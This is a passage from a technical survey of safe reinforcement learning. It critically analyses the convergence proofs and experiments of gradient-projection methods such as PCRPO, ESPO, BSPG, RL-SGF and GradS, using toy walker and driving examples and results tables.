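If the policy stays in the band, the correct conclusion is that it approaches Pareto stationarity. The bracket in the lower bound is never smaller than $2(\|g_r\|^2+\|g_c\|^2)$, so every joint step with conflicting gradients gains at least $\tfrac14\alpha\sin^2\varphi\,(\|g_r\|^2+\|g_c\|^2)$. Rewards and costs are bounded, so $f$ can't increase without limit, and with a fixed step size these gains must tend to zero. In the limit, either both gradients vanish or they become exactly opposite, and both cases are Pareto-stationary.

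Convergence to a Pareto-stationary point is a reasonable result for a multi-objective method, but it doesn't establish which of the many such points the policy approaches. The band restricts the cost to a range, and the proof doesn't show that the policy reaches the best point within it. Fan and colleagues designed their boundary-seeking method to address this gap.

The experiments depart even further from the theorem's setting because they use sampled natural gradients and a trust region, while the proof assumes exact ordinary gradients and a small fixed step size.

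### The ESPO paper proves convergence under a limit

ESPO, PCRPO's successor, uses the same three zones. In the paper that introduced it, Gu and colleagues write that there is "no existing theoretical analysis for PCRPO". They don't explain what was wrong with the two earlier theorems. Unlike those theorems, their Theorem 4.1 compares the returned policy with the best safe policy and includes the cost limit.

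The proof's conditions are close to CRPO's: finitely many states and actions, a softmax policy, natural-gradient updates, and about $T$ evaluation steps per update. The lower slack $h^-$ is 0, and the upper slack is proportional to $1/\sqrt T$. With high probability, the reward gap and the constraint violation then shrink like $1/\sqrt T$, the same rate as CRPO's. Gu and colleagues say that the result also applies to PCRPO.

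To handle conflict, the proof rewrites the projected update as a weighted sum of the original gradients. If the joint step gives weight $x_r$ to the projected reward gradient and $x_c=1-x_r$ to the projected safety gradient, the update is $y_r g_r+y_c g_c$ with

$$y_r=x_r-x_c\cos\varphi\,\frac{\|g_c\|}{\|g_r\|},\qquad y_c=x_c-x_r\cos\varphi\,\frac{\|g_r\|}{\|g_c\|}.$$

The cosine is negative under conflict, so $y_r\ge x_r$ and $y_c\ge x_c$. The paper's appendix has a plus sign in place of each minus, a positive cosine under conflict, and the wrong weight on each correction. These errors happen not to change the two inequalities.

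The budget argument works much as before. A joint step moves the policy towards any policy that does better on the weighted sum of reward and safety. The returned policy is again picked at random, but with unequal weights. A policy has weight 1 if ESPO took a reward step from it, $x_r$ or $y_r$ if it took a joint step, and 0 if it took a cost step. The proof also requires $x_r\ge\tfrac12$, so that joint steps get enough weight.

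The condition $h^-=0$ ensures that every policy in the band has an estimated cost of at least the limit $b$. The best safe policy costs no more than that, so lowering cost also moves the policy towards the best safe one, apart from estimation error. If the band extended below the limit, a policy there might already cost less than the best safe policy, and lowering its cost further could move it away. The theorem therefore doesn't cover the two-sided bands that PCRPO used on SafetyWalker, such as the one from 20 to 60. It also doesn't cover a band that narrows during a run, because the slack is set from the planned length of the run and then stays fixed.

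The theorem is also stated too strongly in one detail. It compares the returned policy's cost with the best safe policy's cost, but the proof compares it with the budget $b$. These are equal only if the best safe policy uses the whole budget.

### The same proof works without projection

Projection enters the proof of Theorem 4.1 only through the weights $y_r$ and $y_c$. The proof works for any joint step that is a non-negative combination of the two gradients with enough weight on reward. The plain average, which gives each gradient a weight of one half, qualifies. Theorem 4.1 therefore shows that a suitable band preserves CRPO's convergence rate, but it doesn't show that projecting inside the band helps. It also can't replace the experiment missing from the last section, a slack band with plain averaging.

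The proof is simpler for the plain average. Each step contributes an error that grows with the size of its weights, and the plain average's weights add up to 1, whereas the projected weights have no upper limit. If the safety gradient is ten times as long as the reward gradient and the cosine is $-0.9$, projection turns equal starting weights into a reward weight of $y_r=5$. Gu and colleagues replace the sum of these errors with a bound that holds only if the projected weights stay moderate, but the theorem has no condition to ensure this. Capping the length of the joint step would be one way to fix the proof.

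In the finite setting, the conflict test can find a conflict where there is none. The PCRPO paper defines the reward gradient there as the table of values $Q_r$ and the safety gradient as the table $-Q_c$, both divided by $1-\gamma$. If rewards and costs are never negative, as the ESPO proof assumes, the inner product of these tables can never be positive. For example, take one state with two actions, where $Q_r=(2,1)$ and $Q_c=(1,2)$. The first action is better for both reward and cost, so the two goals don't conflict, but the inner product of $Q_r$ and $-Q_c$ is $-4$, which counts as a conflict under the test. Subtracting each state's average value from its entries in each table fixes this without changing the effect of a pure reward or cost step. The PCRPO experiments use advantages, which already have the average subtracted.

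### Noise and the combination weights

The proofs of the $1/\sqrt T$ rates require value estimates to become more accurate as the run gets longer. In practice, the amount of data per update is usually fixed, so the estimates remain noisy. In the PCRPO paper, Gu and colleagues cite a 2022 analysis by Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, which found that gradient manipulation may fail to converge to an optimal solution with such noise. The main cause is that the method computes its combination weights from the same noisy gradients it combines.

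Write $\hat g_c$ for the estimated safety gradient and $\lambda_c$ for its weight. The average contribution of safety to the update is

$$\mathbb{E}[\lambda_c\hat g_c]=\mathbb{E}[\lambda_c]\,\mathbb{E}[\hat g_c]+\mathrm{Cov}(\lambda_c,\hat g_c).$$

A fixed weight makes the covariance zero, so the noise averages out, but projection makes the weight depend on the noise. In the earlier example of noisy gradients, the reward gradient was $(2,0)$ and the estimated safety gradient was $(-1,1)$ or $(1,1)$ with equal probability. The first estimate conflicts with the reward gradient and gets a weight of 1, while the second doesn't and gets a weight of 0.5. The weighted gradients average $(-0.25,0.75)$. The average weight times the average gradient is $(0,0.75)$, so the correlation adds $(-0.25,0)$, which points directly opposite to the reward gradient.

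An agent could remove this correlation by computing the weights from one batch of data and the gradients from another. The average update would then be a non-negative combination of the true gradients, but the weights could still be wrong on average. Suppose the true gradients are exactly opposite, $(1,0)$ for reward and $(-1,0)$ for safety, so exact projection would leave the policy unchanged. Suppose the agent estimates the safety gradient as $(-1,1)$ or $(-1,-1)$ with equal probability. Both estimates give weights of 1 on reward and 0.75 on safety, so the weights don't correlate with the noise. The average update is still $(0.25,0)$, which raises both reward and cost, whereas plain averaging would give zero. If the noise were in the reward gradient instead, it would push the policy towards lower cost.

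Correcting this second bias requires the noise to be smaller as well as independent. If the error in the example were a tenth as large, which would take about a hundred times as much data, the drift would fall from 0.25 to about 0.005. Gu and colleagues suggest a remedy of this kind, more accurate value estimates. The $1/\sqrt T$ theorems also require less noise, which is why their total data grows like $T^2$. PCRPO's experiments on Safety-MuJoCo didn't meet this requirement because they used 16,000 steps per update throughout.

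### A safe final policy and a safe training run

The violation bounds for CRPO and ESPO apply to the policy that the method returns. The agent also has to run all the other policies, including every one that failed the cost test, and in the finite setting it runs each of them for about $T$ evaluation steps.

CRPO's budget inequality implies that the total excess cost over $T$ updates grows no faster than $\sqrt T$, provided that the policies that passed the test don't have a higher average reward than the best safe policy. This follows from keeping each failed policy's actual excess cost in the sum instead of replacing it with the tolerance. The average excess therefore tends to zero, but the total has no fixed bound, and a single early policy may be far over the limit.

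Gu and colleagues prove a stronger property for ESPO, that once the cost has fallen to $b+h^+$ or below, it never rises above that level again, so the method stops taking steps that optimise cost alone. They report that ESPO spent 99.4 per cent of its iterations at least partly optimising reward, against 35.6 per cent for CRPO. The proof assumes exact knowledge of the cost and a free choice of weights at every step. Inside the band it puts all the weight on safety, $x_c=1$, whereas the convergence theorem needs $x_r\ge\tfrac12$. The paper therefore doesn't show that one setting of ESPO both converges and keeps the cost from rising above $b+h^+$ again.

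The sign and weight errors also affect the convergence proof. The proof treats a step with $x_c=1$ as a pure cost step, but when the gradients conflict, the update is the projected safety gradient $g_c^+$, which still contains some of the reward gradient. For ordinary gradients the conclusion still holds, because a step along $g_c^+$ lowers cost if the angle between the two gradients is less than 180 degrees and the step size is below $2/L$.

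Li and colleagues prove that, with high probability, every policy the agent runs from the first episode onward is safe, meaning that its expected cost stays within the limit. An individual episode may still exceed the limit. Their problem has several reward objectives, which they combine into one number according to a stated preference. With a single reward, this is ordinary reward maximisation. Their algorithm combines optimistic estimates of reward with pessimistic estimates of cost, as does the algorithm of Liu, Zhou and colleagues described at the start.

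Here too, the agent must start with a strictly safe policy and know its cost. For autonomous driving, Li and colleagues suggest a cautious rule-based controller with strict speed limits. If the agent knows the policy but not its cost, it can estimate the cost conservatively and avoid any violation. If it knows neither, it must first search for a strictly safe policy, and the total violation stays below a constant. CRPO and PCRPO don't need a safe policy to start from. Gu and colleagues count this as an advantage, but it means the first policies may be unsafe.

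Even with this stronger safety, the gap to the best safe policy still shrinks like $1/\sqrt T$, where $T$ now counts episodes instead of updates. CRPO needs about $T^2$ evaluation steps for $T$ updates, so its guaranteed gap shrinks only like the inverse fourth root of the amount of data. Li and colleagues also return a single policy instead of a random pick, by averaging the occupancy measures of the policies that the agent ran and recovering a policy from the average. The recovered policy is safe if all those policies are.

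However, the method works directly on occupancy measures, here a table with an entry for every combination of time step, state, action and next state. Such a table is manageable for a problem with 10 states and 4 actions, but it can't be built for the walker, whose positions, velocities and torques are continuous.

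## Where does the policy come to rest, and when does it stall?

PCRPO's proof does not determine which Pareto-stationary policy the method reaches. A problem with two parameters shows what decides it. Let

$$J_r=-(x-2)^2-y^2,\qquad J_c=x^2+y^2,\qquad b=1,$$

with a slack of 0.5 on each side, so the band runs from 0.5 to 1.5. Here $x$ could be a walker's speed and $y$ a wobble that makes both reward and cost worse. Reward is highest at a speed of 2 and cost is lowest at a standstill. The best safe policy has a speed of 1 and no wobble. It earns a reward of −1 and uses the whole cost budget.

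### Projection removes the wobble but leaves the speed alone

The gradients are $g_r=(2(2-x),-2y)$ and $g_c=(-2x,-2y)$. When $y=0$ and the speed is between 0 and 2, they point in exactly opposite directions, with the reward gradient towards higher speed and the safety gradient towards lower speed. Each projection is therefore zero, and so is the update.

Inside the band, this happens at every speed from 0.71 to 1.22. PCRPO can therefore stop at 0.8, where the cost is 0.64 and the reward is −1.44, well short of what the limit allows. It can also stop at 1.2, where the cost is 1.44 and exceeds the limit. ESPO can stop at the same places, because two zero vectors still sum to zero when their weights change.

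The starting point determines where the policy stops. As with PCGrad, a small projected step of size $\alpha$ improves each objective by $\tfrac{\alpha}{2}\sin^2\varphi$ times its squared gradient length. The squared lengths here are four times the cost and four times the reward shortfall, $-J_r$. The step therefore cuts the cost and the shortfall by the same fraction, $2\alpha\sin^2\varphi$, and their ratio stays fixed until the wobble is gone.

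| Start (x, y) | Cost at start | Final speed | Final cost | Final reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.625, 0.9) | 1.20 | 0.8 | 0.64 | −1.44 |
| (1, 0.5) | 1.25 | 1.0 | 1.00 | −1.00 |
| (1.208, 0.2) | 1.50 | 1.2 | 1.44 | −0.64 |

A policy ends at the optimum only if it enters the projected phase at a speed of exactly 1. The cost limit affects the result only through the edges of the band.

Yu and colleagues prove that, for convex losses, PCGrad converges either to the lowest total loss or to a point where the two gradients are exactly opposite. *In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning* shows that, with two objectives, PCGrad stops wherever the gradients are exactly opposite, whatever the shape of the losses, so the result also applies to neural networks.

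### Inside the band, cost can only drift down

A small step with exact gradients never raises cost inside the band. When the reward and cost gradients conflict, the projected step lowers cost or leaves it unchanged, and when they don't, their plain average lowers it at a rate of at least $\tfrac12\|g_c\|^2$. A policy in the band therefore either stalls there or leaves through the lower edge, where pure reward steps push it back in.

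Policies that enter the band from outside tend to stop just past the edge they crossed. With a step size of 0.01, a walker that starts at a standstill takes 22 reward steps, enters the band at a speed of 0.72 and stops there with a cost of 0.52. A walker that starts at the fastest useful speed, 2, takes 25 cost steps and stops at a speed of 1.21 with a cost of 1.46. Gu and colleagues saw similar behaviour on SafetyWalker, where the cost ended up at the edge of a fixed band.

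Yu and colleagues argue that the gradients are unlikely to be exactly opposite in practice because each batch gives noisy gradients. They acknowledge that progress could be slow when the gradients are nearly opposite, but they did not see this in their experiments. Noise keeps the policy from stopping completely, but the bias it adds to the update does not depend on the limit, so it does not move the policy toward the limit.

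A trust region also keeps the policy from stopping completely, because it scales even a tiny update up to full length. From a speed of 0.8 and a wobble of 0.05, a projected step of length 0.1 overshoots to a wobble of −0.05, and the next step brings the wobble back. Each step also raises the speed by about 0.002, because the path curves.

The policy drifts towards a speed of 1, where reward minus cost is highest. This is also the best safe speed here, but only because the cost limit is 1. If the limit were 0.81, the best safe speed would be 0.9, and the policy would drift past it.

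### Shrinking the band brings back the switching

Narrowing the band shrinks the range of costs at which the policy can stall. If the lower edge rises above a stalled policy's cost, PCRPO takes another reward step. If the upper edge falls below that cost, PCRPO takes a cost step. Either way, the policy moves towards the limit.

But near a speed of 1, a reward step of size 0.01 raises cost by about 0.04. Once the band is narrower than that, one step can jump across it. With no slack left, the method makes hard switches like CRPO's, so the speed alternates between about 0.99 and 1.01, and the cost between 0.98 and 1.02. Reducing the step size along with the band would make the swings smaller but would also slow learning.

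PCRPO's published rule stops shrinking the band well before this point, leaving about 37 per cent of the original slack. In the example, the final band runs from 0.82 to 1.18, and a policy whose cost rises from below ends with a cost between 0.82 and 0.86. On SafetyWalker, the same rule would narrow a band of 20–60 to about 33–47, so the rule alone doesn't explain why the cost settled at the limit of 40.

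### BSPG adds a pull towards the limit

Fan and colleagues published boundary-seeking policy gradient (BSPG) in August 2026. Since the angle between the gradients doesn't show how much of the cost budget remains, the update has a separate term for it. If $\delta=J_c-b$ is the signed distance from the limit, the update direction is

$$d=\underbrace{g_r-\frac{\langle g_r,g_c\rangle}{\|g_c\|^2}\,g_c}_{\text{reward at constant cost}}+\ \beta\,\delta\,\frac{g_c}{\|g_c\|+\varepsilon}.$$

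The first term is the projected reward gradient, which BSPG uses whether or not the gradients conflict. The second term lowers the cost when it is above the limit ($\delta$ is positive) and raises it when it is below ($\delta$ is negative). $\beta$, written as $\eta$ in the paper, controls the strength of this correction, and $\varepsilon$ is a small number that prevents division by zero.

In the example, the first term removes the wobble and the second adjusts the speed. Without the wobble and with $\varepsilon=0$, the update becomes $x\leftarrow x-\alpha\beta(x^2-1)$. The table shows the cost when BSPG takes over from each of PCRPO's bad stopping points, with $\alpha\beta=0.1$.

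| Updates | Cost from x = 0.8 | Cost from x = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.64 | 1.44 |
| 1 | 0.70 | 1.34 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 1.26 |
| 5 | 0.86 | 1.12 |
| 10 | 0.95 | 1.04 |

Both runs approach the optimum. Near the limit, each update multiplies the distance $\delta$ by about $1-\alpha\beta\|g_c\|$, which is 0.8 here. If the cost is steep enough that $\alpha\beta\|g_c\|$ exceeds 1, the update overshoots the limit, and above 2 each overshoot is larger than the last. Belouadah and colleagues' method, CSPO, addresses this kind of overshoot by making the correction's size depend on the length of the cost gradient.

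Fan and colleagues also work out how much reward unused budget can buy. Moving a fraction $m$ of the way to the limit changes reward by about

$$m\,|\delta|\,\frac{-\langle g_r,g_c\rangle}{\|g_c\|^2}.$$

At a speed of 0.8, using one more unit of the budget adds about 1.5 units of reward. Using half of the remaining 0.36 units of budget should therefore raise the reward by 0.27, and the actual gain is 0.26. The formula gives a gain only when the gradients conflict.

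### What do BSPG's theorems guarantee?

The main theorem is that $\delta$ converges to zero from either side. This holds if the gradients are exact, bounded by a constant $G$, and change at a limited rate. The safety gradient must also never be shorter than some $\mu>0$, and the step sizes $\alpha_t$ must shrink, but slowly enough that their sum is infinite.

The proof tracks $\tfrac12\delta^2$. The reward term doesn't affect cost to first order, so only the correction and an error from curvature remain:

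$$\tfrac12\delta_{t+1}^2\ \le\ \tfrac12\delta_t^2-\alpha_t\,\frac{\beta\mu^2}{G+\varepsilon}\,\delta_t^2+C\alpha_t^2 .$$

If we run $T$ updates with a fixed step size proportional to $1/\sqrt T$, adding up these inequalities shows that the average of $\delta^2$ is at most a constant times $1/\sqrt T$. The bound on the typical distance $\delta$ therefore shrinks only like $1/T^{1/4}$, so cutting it to a tenth would take 10,000 times as many updates. Convergence is much faster in the example, where $\delta$ shrinks by about a fifth at each update near the limit.

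A separate theorem shows that if the parameters converge, they converge to a point exactly on the limit where no small step along the limit improves reward. Fan and colleagues prove that such a point satisfies the KKT conditions, but only by assuming that it is also a local reward maximum among safe policies.

They compare this with PCRPO, which they describe as converging to a KKT point within the limit. The example contradicts this. A speed of 0.8 violates the KKT conditions because the cost is below the limit, but balancing the gradients still requires a positive weight. A speed of 1.2 violates them because the cost exceeds the limit.

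### BSPG has one benchmark test

Fan and colleagues compared BSPG with CRPO and ESPO on SafetyPointGoal1, a navigation task in which a small robot must reach goals while avoiding hazards. BSPG earned the most reward and kept its cost near the limit, while the other two settled well inside the safe region. The paper shows these results as curves, without final scores.

The result matches the diagnosis, but the comparison doesn't isolate the cause. ESPO can stall below the limit if its band extends there. CRPO can't stall this way because it has no joint steps, and it stayed close to its limits in Xu and colleagues' simpler tasks. Something else, such as large cost steps or noisy cost estimates, must have kept CRPO well below the limit here.

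BSPG's advantage also depends on which methods it is compared with. In Belouadah and colleagues' tests on a similar goal task, PPO-Lagrangian and CPO both finished close to the limit, so BSPG's advantage over them could be much smaller or absent. Fan and colleagues caution that their result does not establish a general ranking across tasks.

The tested algorithm also differs from the one in the theorems. It estimates both gradients with PPO's standard clipped objectives and then rescales them to length 1. It estimates $\delta$ from a learned cost predictor, adjusted using the costs in the latest batch, and caps the result. Fan and colleagues call the estimator a heuristic and do not claim it is unbiased. They state that their convergence results do not cover this version.

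### When the pull to the limit is a mistake

BSPG raises the cost to the limit even when doing so lowers reward. Suppose the limit in the example is 9 instead of 1. The best speed is still 2, which gives a reward of 0 and is now safe because its cost is 4. But BSPG would keep increasing the speed until it reached 3, where the cost is 9 and the reward is −1. Slowing down from there would raise the reward and lower the cost, but BSPG removes this shared direction from the reward gradient and the correction is zero, so the speed stays at 3. The balancing weight would have to be −1/3, which violates the KKT conditions.

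PCRPO and the Lagrangian method would both stay at the best speed in this case, because they optimize only reward when cost is well below the limit. Fan and colleagues present it as an advantage that BSPG keeps correcting after a Lagrangian multiplier would have reached zero. That helps only if the optimum is on the limit, and users may not know whether it is. A simple safeguard would be to raise cost only when the gradients conflict, since otherwise the unused budget has no first-order value.

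Approaching the limit from both sides is also a drawback if safety matters during training. Even a policy exactly on the limit can cross it, because the reward step is straight and the limit is curved. In the example, a step of size 0.05 from $(0.6,0.8)$ raises the cost from 1 to 1.026, and the correction then brings it back. With noisy estimates, a policy that hovers around the limit could be unsafe for much of training. Aiming for a cost below the limit would leave a margin but give up some reward.

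The requirement for a nonzero safety gradient is also restrictive. At a standstill in the example, $g_c=0$ and the projection is undefined. A real walker that stays well below its speed limit has no safety gradient either. The practical version avoids dividing by zero, but rescaling can turn a tiny, noisy gradient into one of nearly full length. The correction then pushes the policy in an almost random direction, and it is strongest, up to the cap, when the policy is far below the limit.

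### Approaching the limit from the safe side only

Mestres, Marzabal and Cortés (2025), in *Anytime Safe Reinforcement Learning*, give a method that avoids two of these problems. RL-SGF (Reinforcement Learning-based Safe Gradient Flow) chooses the change in parameters $u$ by solving

$$\max_u\ \langle g_r,u\rangle-\frac{\|u\|^2}{2\alpha}\quad\text{subject to}\quad \alpha k\,(J_c-b)-\langle g_c,u\rangle+\frac{\|u\|^2}{2\alpha}\le0 .$$

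Without the constraint, the solution would be an ordinary reward step, $u=\alpha g_r$. If $\alpha$ is small enough, the last term of the constraint overestimates how much curvature can raise cost. A safe policy can then use at most a fraction $\alpha k$ of its remaining budget in one update, so it stays safe when the gradients are exact. A larger $k$ lets the policy approach the limit faster.

With $\alpha=0.1$ and $k=9$, values from one of the paper's experiments, a walker that starts at a speed of 0.8 has a cost of 0.64. Its cost rises to 0.88, 0.98 and 1.00 over the first three updates but stays below the limit. If the limit is 9, a walker at the best speed of 2 stays there. Mestres and colleagues prove that the update at a safe policy is zero only if the policy is a KKT point, so the method can't stall at a policy like $x=0.8$.

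Recovery from an unsafe policy is less certain. At a speed of 1.2, the problem has no solution with $k=9$ but has one with $k=1$. In general, a solution exists only if $\|g_c\|^2\ge2k(J_c-b)$, so a policy far over the limit may need a different rule to bring it back under the limit.

In small experiments on a two-dimensional navigation task with five obstacles, the researchers compared RL-SGF with CPO and a primal-dual method started at two multiplier values. The table shows average return near the end of training and, in brackets, the share of safe policies during training.

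| Robot | Primal-dual, multiplier from 0 | Primal-dual, multiplier from 4 | CPO | RL-SGF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moves in any direction | −53.0 (26.7%) | −55.5 (85.4%) | −41.3 (99.9%) | −40.0 (almost 100%) |
| Must steer | −60.5 (2.2%) | −60.7 (83.3%) | −61.5 (99.7%) | −48.0 (99.8%) |

The robot that could move in any direction started from a policy designed to avoid the obstacles. The steering robot started from random parameters, which were usually unsafe, but RL-SGF still recovered. CPO was almost as safe as RL-SGF in both cases, so RL-SGF's clearest gain was in reward on the steering task.

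With sampled gradients, Mestres and colleagues prove that the next policy will be safe with high probability if the agent runs enough episodes before each update. The required number grows without bound as a policy settles on the safety limit, where the optimum usually lies, because the remaining budget and the step both shrink to zero. Their task needed far fewer episodes than this suggests. With 10 episodes per update, fewer than 0.4 per cent of policies were unsafe, and with 400 none were. *Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning with Anytime Safety Guarantees via Robust Safe Gradient Flow* (2025) develops a related method that can reuse old data, and proves that its continuous-time version also comes to rest only at KKT points.

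## What changes when there are several safety constraints?

Most of the methods so far balance one reward against one cost. A self-driving car has several costs, each with its own limit. Write $J_i$ for the expected cost of constraint $i$, $b_i$ for its limit and $g_i$ for its safety gradient, the direction that lowers $J_i$ fastest. At a constrained optimum, the first KKT condition becomes

$$g_r+\sum_i\lambda_i g_i=0,$$

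with $\lambda_i=0$ for every constraint that isn't tight. The reward gradient then points directly against a weighted sum of the safety gradients, but it need not oppose any single one of them. The safety gradients can also conflict with each other, so an update that makes the car safer in one respect can make it less safe in another.

### Redundant and conflicting constraints

Yao, Liu and colleagues introduced GradS (gradient shaping) in *Gradient Shaping for Multi-Constraint Safe Reinforcement Learning*. Their example is a car that must stay in its lane, avoid other vehicles and keep above a minimum speed so it doesn't cause congestion. Changes that keep the car in its lane may also prevent collisions, which makes those two constraints redundant. If the car stays in its lane by slowing down, the lane constraint conflicts with the minimum speed.

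Yao and colleagues call two safety constraints redundant if the cosine of the angle between their gradients is at least a threshold $\kappa$, and conflicting if it is at most $-\sigma$. The gradients depend on the current policy, so the same two constraints can be redundant early in training and independent later.

Redundant and conflicting constraints don't change which policy is best, and the researchers acknowledge that simply averaging the gradients should lead to it, but both cause problems during training. In a Lagrangian method, redundant constraints each have a multiplier, and all the multipliers rise when the car drives badly. Their combined penalty is larger than a single constraint's would be, so the car becomes too cautious. Conflicting constraints can trap the policy near its starting point, because any move away from it increases one of the costs.

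Conflicting limits may also leave no safe policy, even if the car could meet each limit separately. Yao and colleagues assume that some policy meets every limit.

### How GradS picks a constraint

At each update, GradS takes four steps:

1. Shuffle the $N$ constraints and keep the first.
2. Go through the others in order, keeping each one only if its cosine with every constraint already kept is between $-\sigma$ and $\kappa$.
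3. Pick one of the $K$ kept constraints at random.
4. Multiply its gradient by its multiplier and by $K/N$, then add the result to the reward gradient.

Yao and colleagues compare GradS with three simpler rules. Equal weighting multiplies each safety gradient by its multiplier and adds up the results. Random choice, a Lagrangian adaptation of CRPO, picks one constraint at random and uses it at full strength. Worst-first uses only the constraint whose cost is furthest over its limit.

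In a toy version of the driving example, one parameter sets the car's speed and the other sets how carefully it steers. The safety gradients are $(-3,1)$ for lane keeping, $(-1,1)$ for collision avoidance and $(1,0)$ for minimum speed. Both thresholds are 0.8 and every multiplier is 1. The cosine between the lane-keeping and collision-avoidance gradients is 0.89. The minimum-speed gradient has a cosine of $-0.95$ with lane keeping and $-0.71$ with collision avoidance.

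If lane keeping comes first in the shuffle, GradS drops the other two constraints. Otherwise, it drops only lane keeping. Each constraint therefore has a one in three chance of being picked. The table shows first-order changes in cost per unit of step size, leaving out the reward gradient.

| Rule | Safety part of the update | Lane cost | Collision cost | Low-speed cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GradS picks lane keeping | (−1, 0.33) | −3.33 | −1.33 | +1.00 |
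| GradS picks collision avoidance | (−0.67, 0.67) | −2.67 | −1.33 | +0.67 |
| GradS picks minimum speed | (0.67, 0) | +2.00 | +0.67 | −0.67 |
| GradS, average | (−0.33, 0.33) | −1.33 | −0.67 | +0.33 |
| Random choice, average | (−1, 0.67) | −3.67 | −1.67 | +1.00 |
| Equal weighting | (−3, 2) | −11.00 | −5.00 | +3.00 |
| Worst-first, if collisions are worst | (−1, 1) | −4.00 | −2.00 | +1.00 |

None of these updates lowers all three costs, although the direction $(1,4)$ would. GradS doesn't search for such a direction because it deletes gradients instead of projecting them.

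Choosing one constraint at random gives, on average, the same penalty as weighting the constraints equally, but at a third of the strength. Comparing the two rules therefore also compares a weak penalty with a strong one, at least until the multipliers adjust.

The purpose of GradS is clearer when two constraints are redundant with each other and a third is independent of both. GradS then picks the third constraint half the time and each redundant one a quarter of the time, so the redundant pair counts as a single constraint. Uniform random choice would pick one of the pair in two thirds of updates.

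With only two constraints, GradS as published is almost the same as choosing one at random. If it keeps both gradients, it picks one and uses it at full strength. If it drops one, the random shuffle determines which one remains, and GradS uses that gradient at half strength.

### What happens to an ignored constraint

When GradS picks the minimum-speed constraint in the example, the car speeds up and its lane and collision costs rise. Later updates can correct this, but a real car would drive less safely in the meantime.

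GradS also compares only the directions of the gradients, not how close each cost is to its limit. Suppose the car is well within its lane-keeping limit but has too many collisions. The lane-keeping multiplier is then zero. Whenever lane keeping comes first in the shuffle, GradS drops collision avoidance as redundant and then multiplies the lane-keeping gradient by zero. As a result, a third of updates do not train the car to avoid collisions. Leaving constraints with a zero multiplier out of the shuffle would fix this.

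### GradS in experiments

Yao and colleagues tested the four rules with Lagrangian versions of four standard training algorithms, PPO, TRPO, SAC and DDPG. In the main tasks, a simulated ball, car or drone earns reward for following a circular path and incurs one cost for crossing a boundary and another for going too fast. Harder versions add a cost for going too slowly. The researchers expected the first two costs to be redundant and the two speed costs to conflict.

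The reported cost is the largest ratio of any cost to its limit, so a value above 1 means that the policy broke at least one limit. Each result is an average over five training runs and 20 episodes. The table shows the average across the four algorithms, with reward first and cost in brackets.

| Robot and number of constraints | GradS | Equal weighting | Random choice | Worst-first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
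| Ball, 2 | 250 (1.10) | 238 (1.03) | 279 (2.21) | 251 (1.16) |
| Car, 2 | 217 (1.11) | 142 (2.05) | 221 (1.76) | 157 (1.01) |
| Drone, 2 | 367 (0.92) | 230 (0.84) | 425 (2.21) | 242 (0.84) |
| Ball, 3 | 293 (0.77) | 164 (1.68) | 696 (2.92) | 99 (1.81) |
| Car, 3 | 197 (0.72) | 22 (2.94) | 213 (1.46) | 5 (2.73) |
| Drone, 3 | 551 (1.01) | 312 (1.75) | 633 (3.06) | 314 (1.70) |

These averages are recalculated from the individual results because some of the paper's printed averages don't match them. For example, the paper gives an average reward of 504 for random choice on the ball task with three constraints, but the four individual results average 696.

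GradS's advantage is clearest with three constraints, where it earns much more reward and has much lower costs than equal weighting or worst-first. Random choice earns the most reward on every task, but its costs are well over the limit.

The averages combine very different results from the individual algorithms. On the ball task with three constraints, SAC with equal weighting earned almost no reward and had a cost of 3.57, probably because the ball barely moved and kept falling below the minimum speed. With DDPG, both GradS and equal weighting had a cost of 1.04, and GradS earned only 11 per cent more reward. GradS's average cost of 0.77 is also low largely because its cost with SAC was 0.14. Its average with the other three algorithms was 0.98.

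GradS doesn't reliably keep within the limits either. In 28 results, including those from four further tests in which robots had to reach goals, its cost was above the limit of 1 in 13. Equal weighting exceeded the limit in 20, worst-first in 22 and random choice in 25. Nine of GradS's 13 violations were less than 10 per cent over the limit. Its highest cost was 1.40, with SAC on the two-constraint car task. When a car had to reach goals under two constraints, random choice did slightly better than GradS on both reward (31.4 against 30.6) and cost (1.03 against 1.11).

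The results with two constraints are harder to explain. GradS should differ from random choice only by sometimes halving the safety gradient, which shouldn't by itself make a policy safer. Yet its average cost was about half that of random choice on the ball and drone tasks. The cause may be how the multipliers respond, or how the researchers adapted CRPO for the comparison.

In another test, Yao and colleagues added speed limits and boundaries to the ball task that were similar to the existing ones. GradS's results stayed consistent, while equal weighting and worst-first struggled to learn safe policies. GradS's filter is best suited to near-identical constraints, so the test is weaker evidence of how it handles many different ones. GradS has to compute a separate gradient for each constraint and compare them, which the researchers list as its main limitation.

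### An error that more training doesn't remove

Yao and colleagues give a convergence bound for the safety part of the update, which they analyse without the reward. Write $\hat g$ for the safety gradient that GradS uses and $D$ for the average number of constraints it drops per update. After $T$ updates with step size $\alpha$,

$$\mathbb{E}\|\hat g\|^2\ \le\ \frac{J_c(\theta_0)-J_c^*}{\alpha T}+G^2D+\frac{\alpha G^2L}{2}.$$

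Here $J_c(\theta_0)$ is the starting cost, $J_c^*$ is the lowest possible cost, $G$ is the maximum length of each constraint's gradient, and $L$ limits how quickly the gradients change.

More updates shrink the first term and smaller steps shrink the last, but neither reduces the middle term, which is the error from dropped constraints. If an update follows $g_1$ when the full safety gradient is $g_1+g_2$, it misses $g_2$, whose length can be as large as $G$. Each further dropped constraint can add to the error. Yao and colleagues suggest that the error can help the policy escape a local optimum, but it could also push the policy away from a good one.

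The bound gives no information if GradS drops an average of at least one constraint per update, as it does in the driving example, where the average is 1.33. The middle term alone is then at least $G^2$, and the squared length of $\hat g$ can't exceed $G^2$ anyway when the multipliers are left out, as they are in the theorem. The bound also doesn't include the cost limits, so it can't show that the final policy is safe.

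### Using every safety gradient at once

Another approach is to look for one step that satisfies all the constraints. *CORMA* (2026), a paper on learning from stored data under several constraints, describes an earlier algorithm that does this, SDAC (safe distributional actor-critic). SDAC moves an unsafe policy back towards the safe set by solving a small optimisation problem that includes every constraint's gradient.

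Kim, Hong and colleagues (2025) use a similar recovery step in *Conflict-Averse Gradient Aggregation for Constrained Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*. When the policy breaks any limit, they solve

$$\min_x\ x^\top Hx\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_i-\langle g_i,x\rangle\le b_i\ \text{ for every }i,$$

where $H$ measures how strongly a parameter change affects the policy, as in CPO. The solution is the smallest step that brings every predicted cost within its limit. If this step is longer than the trust region allows, they shorten it.

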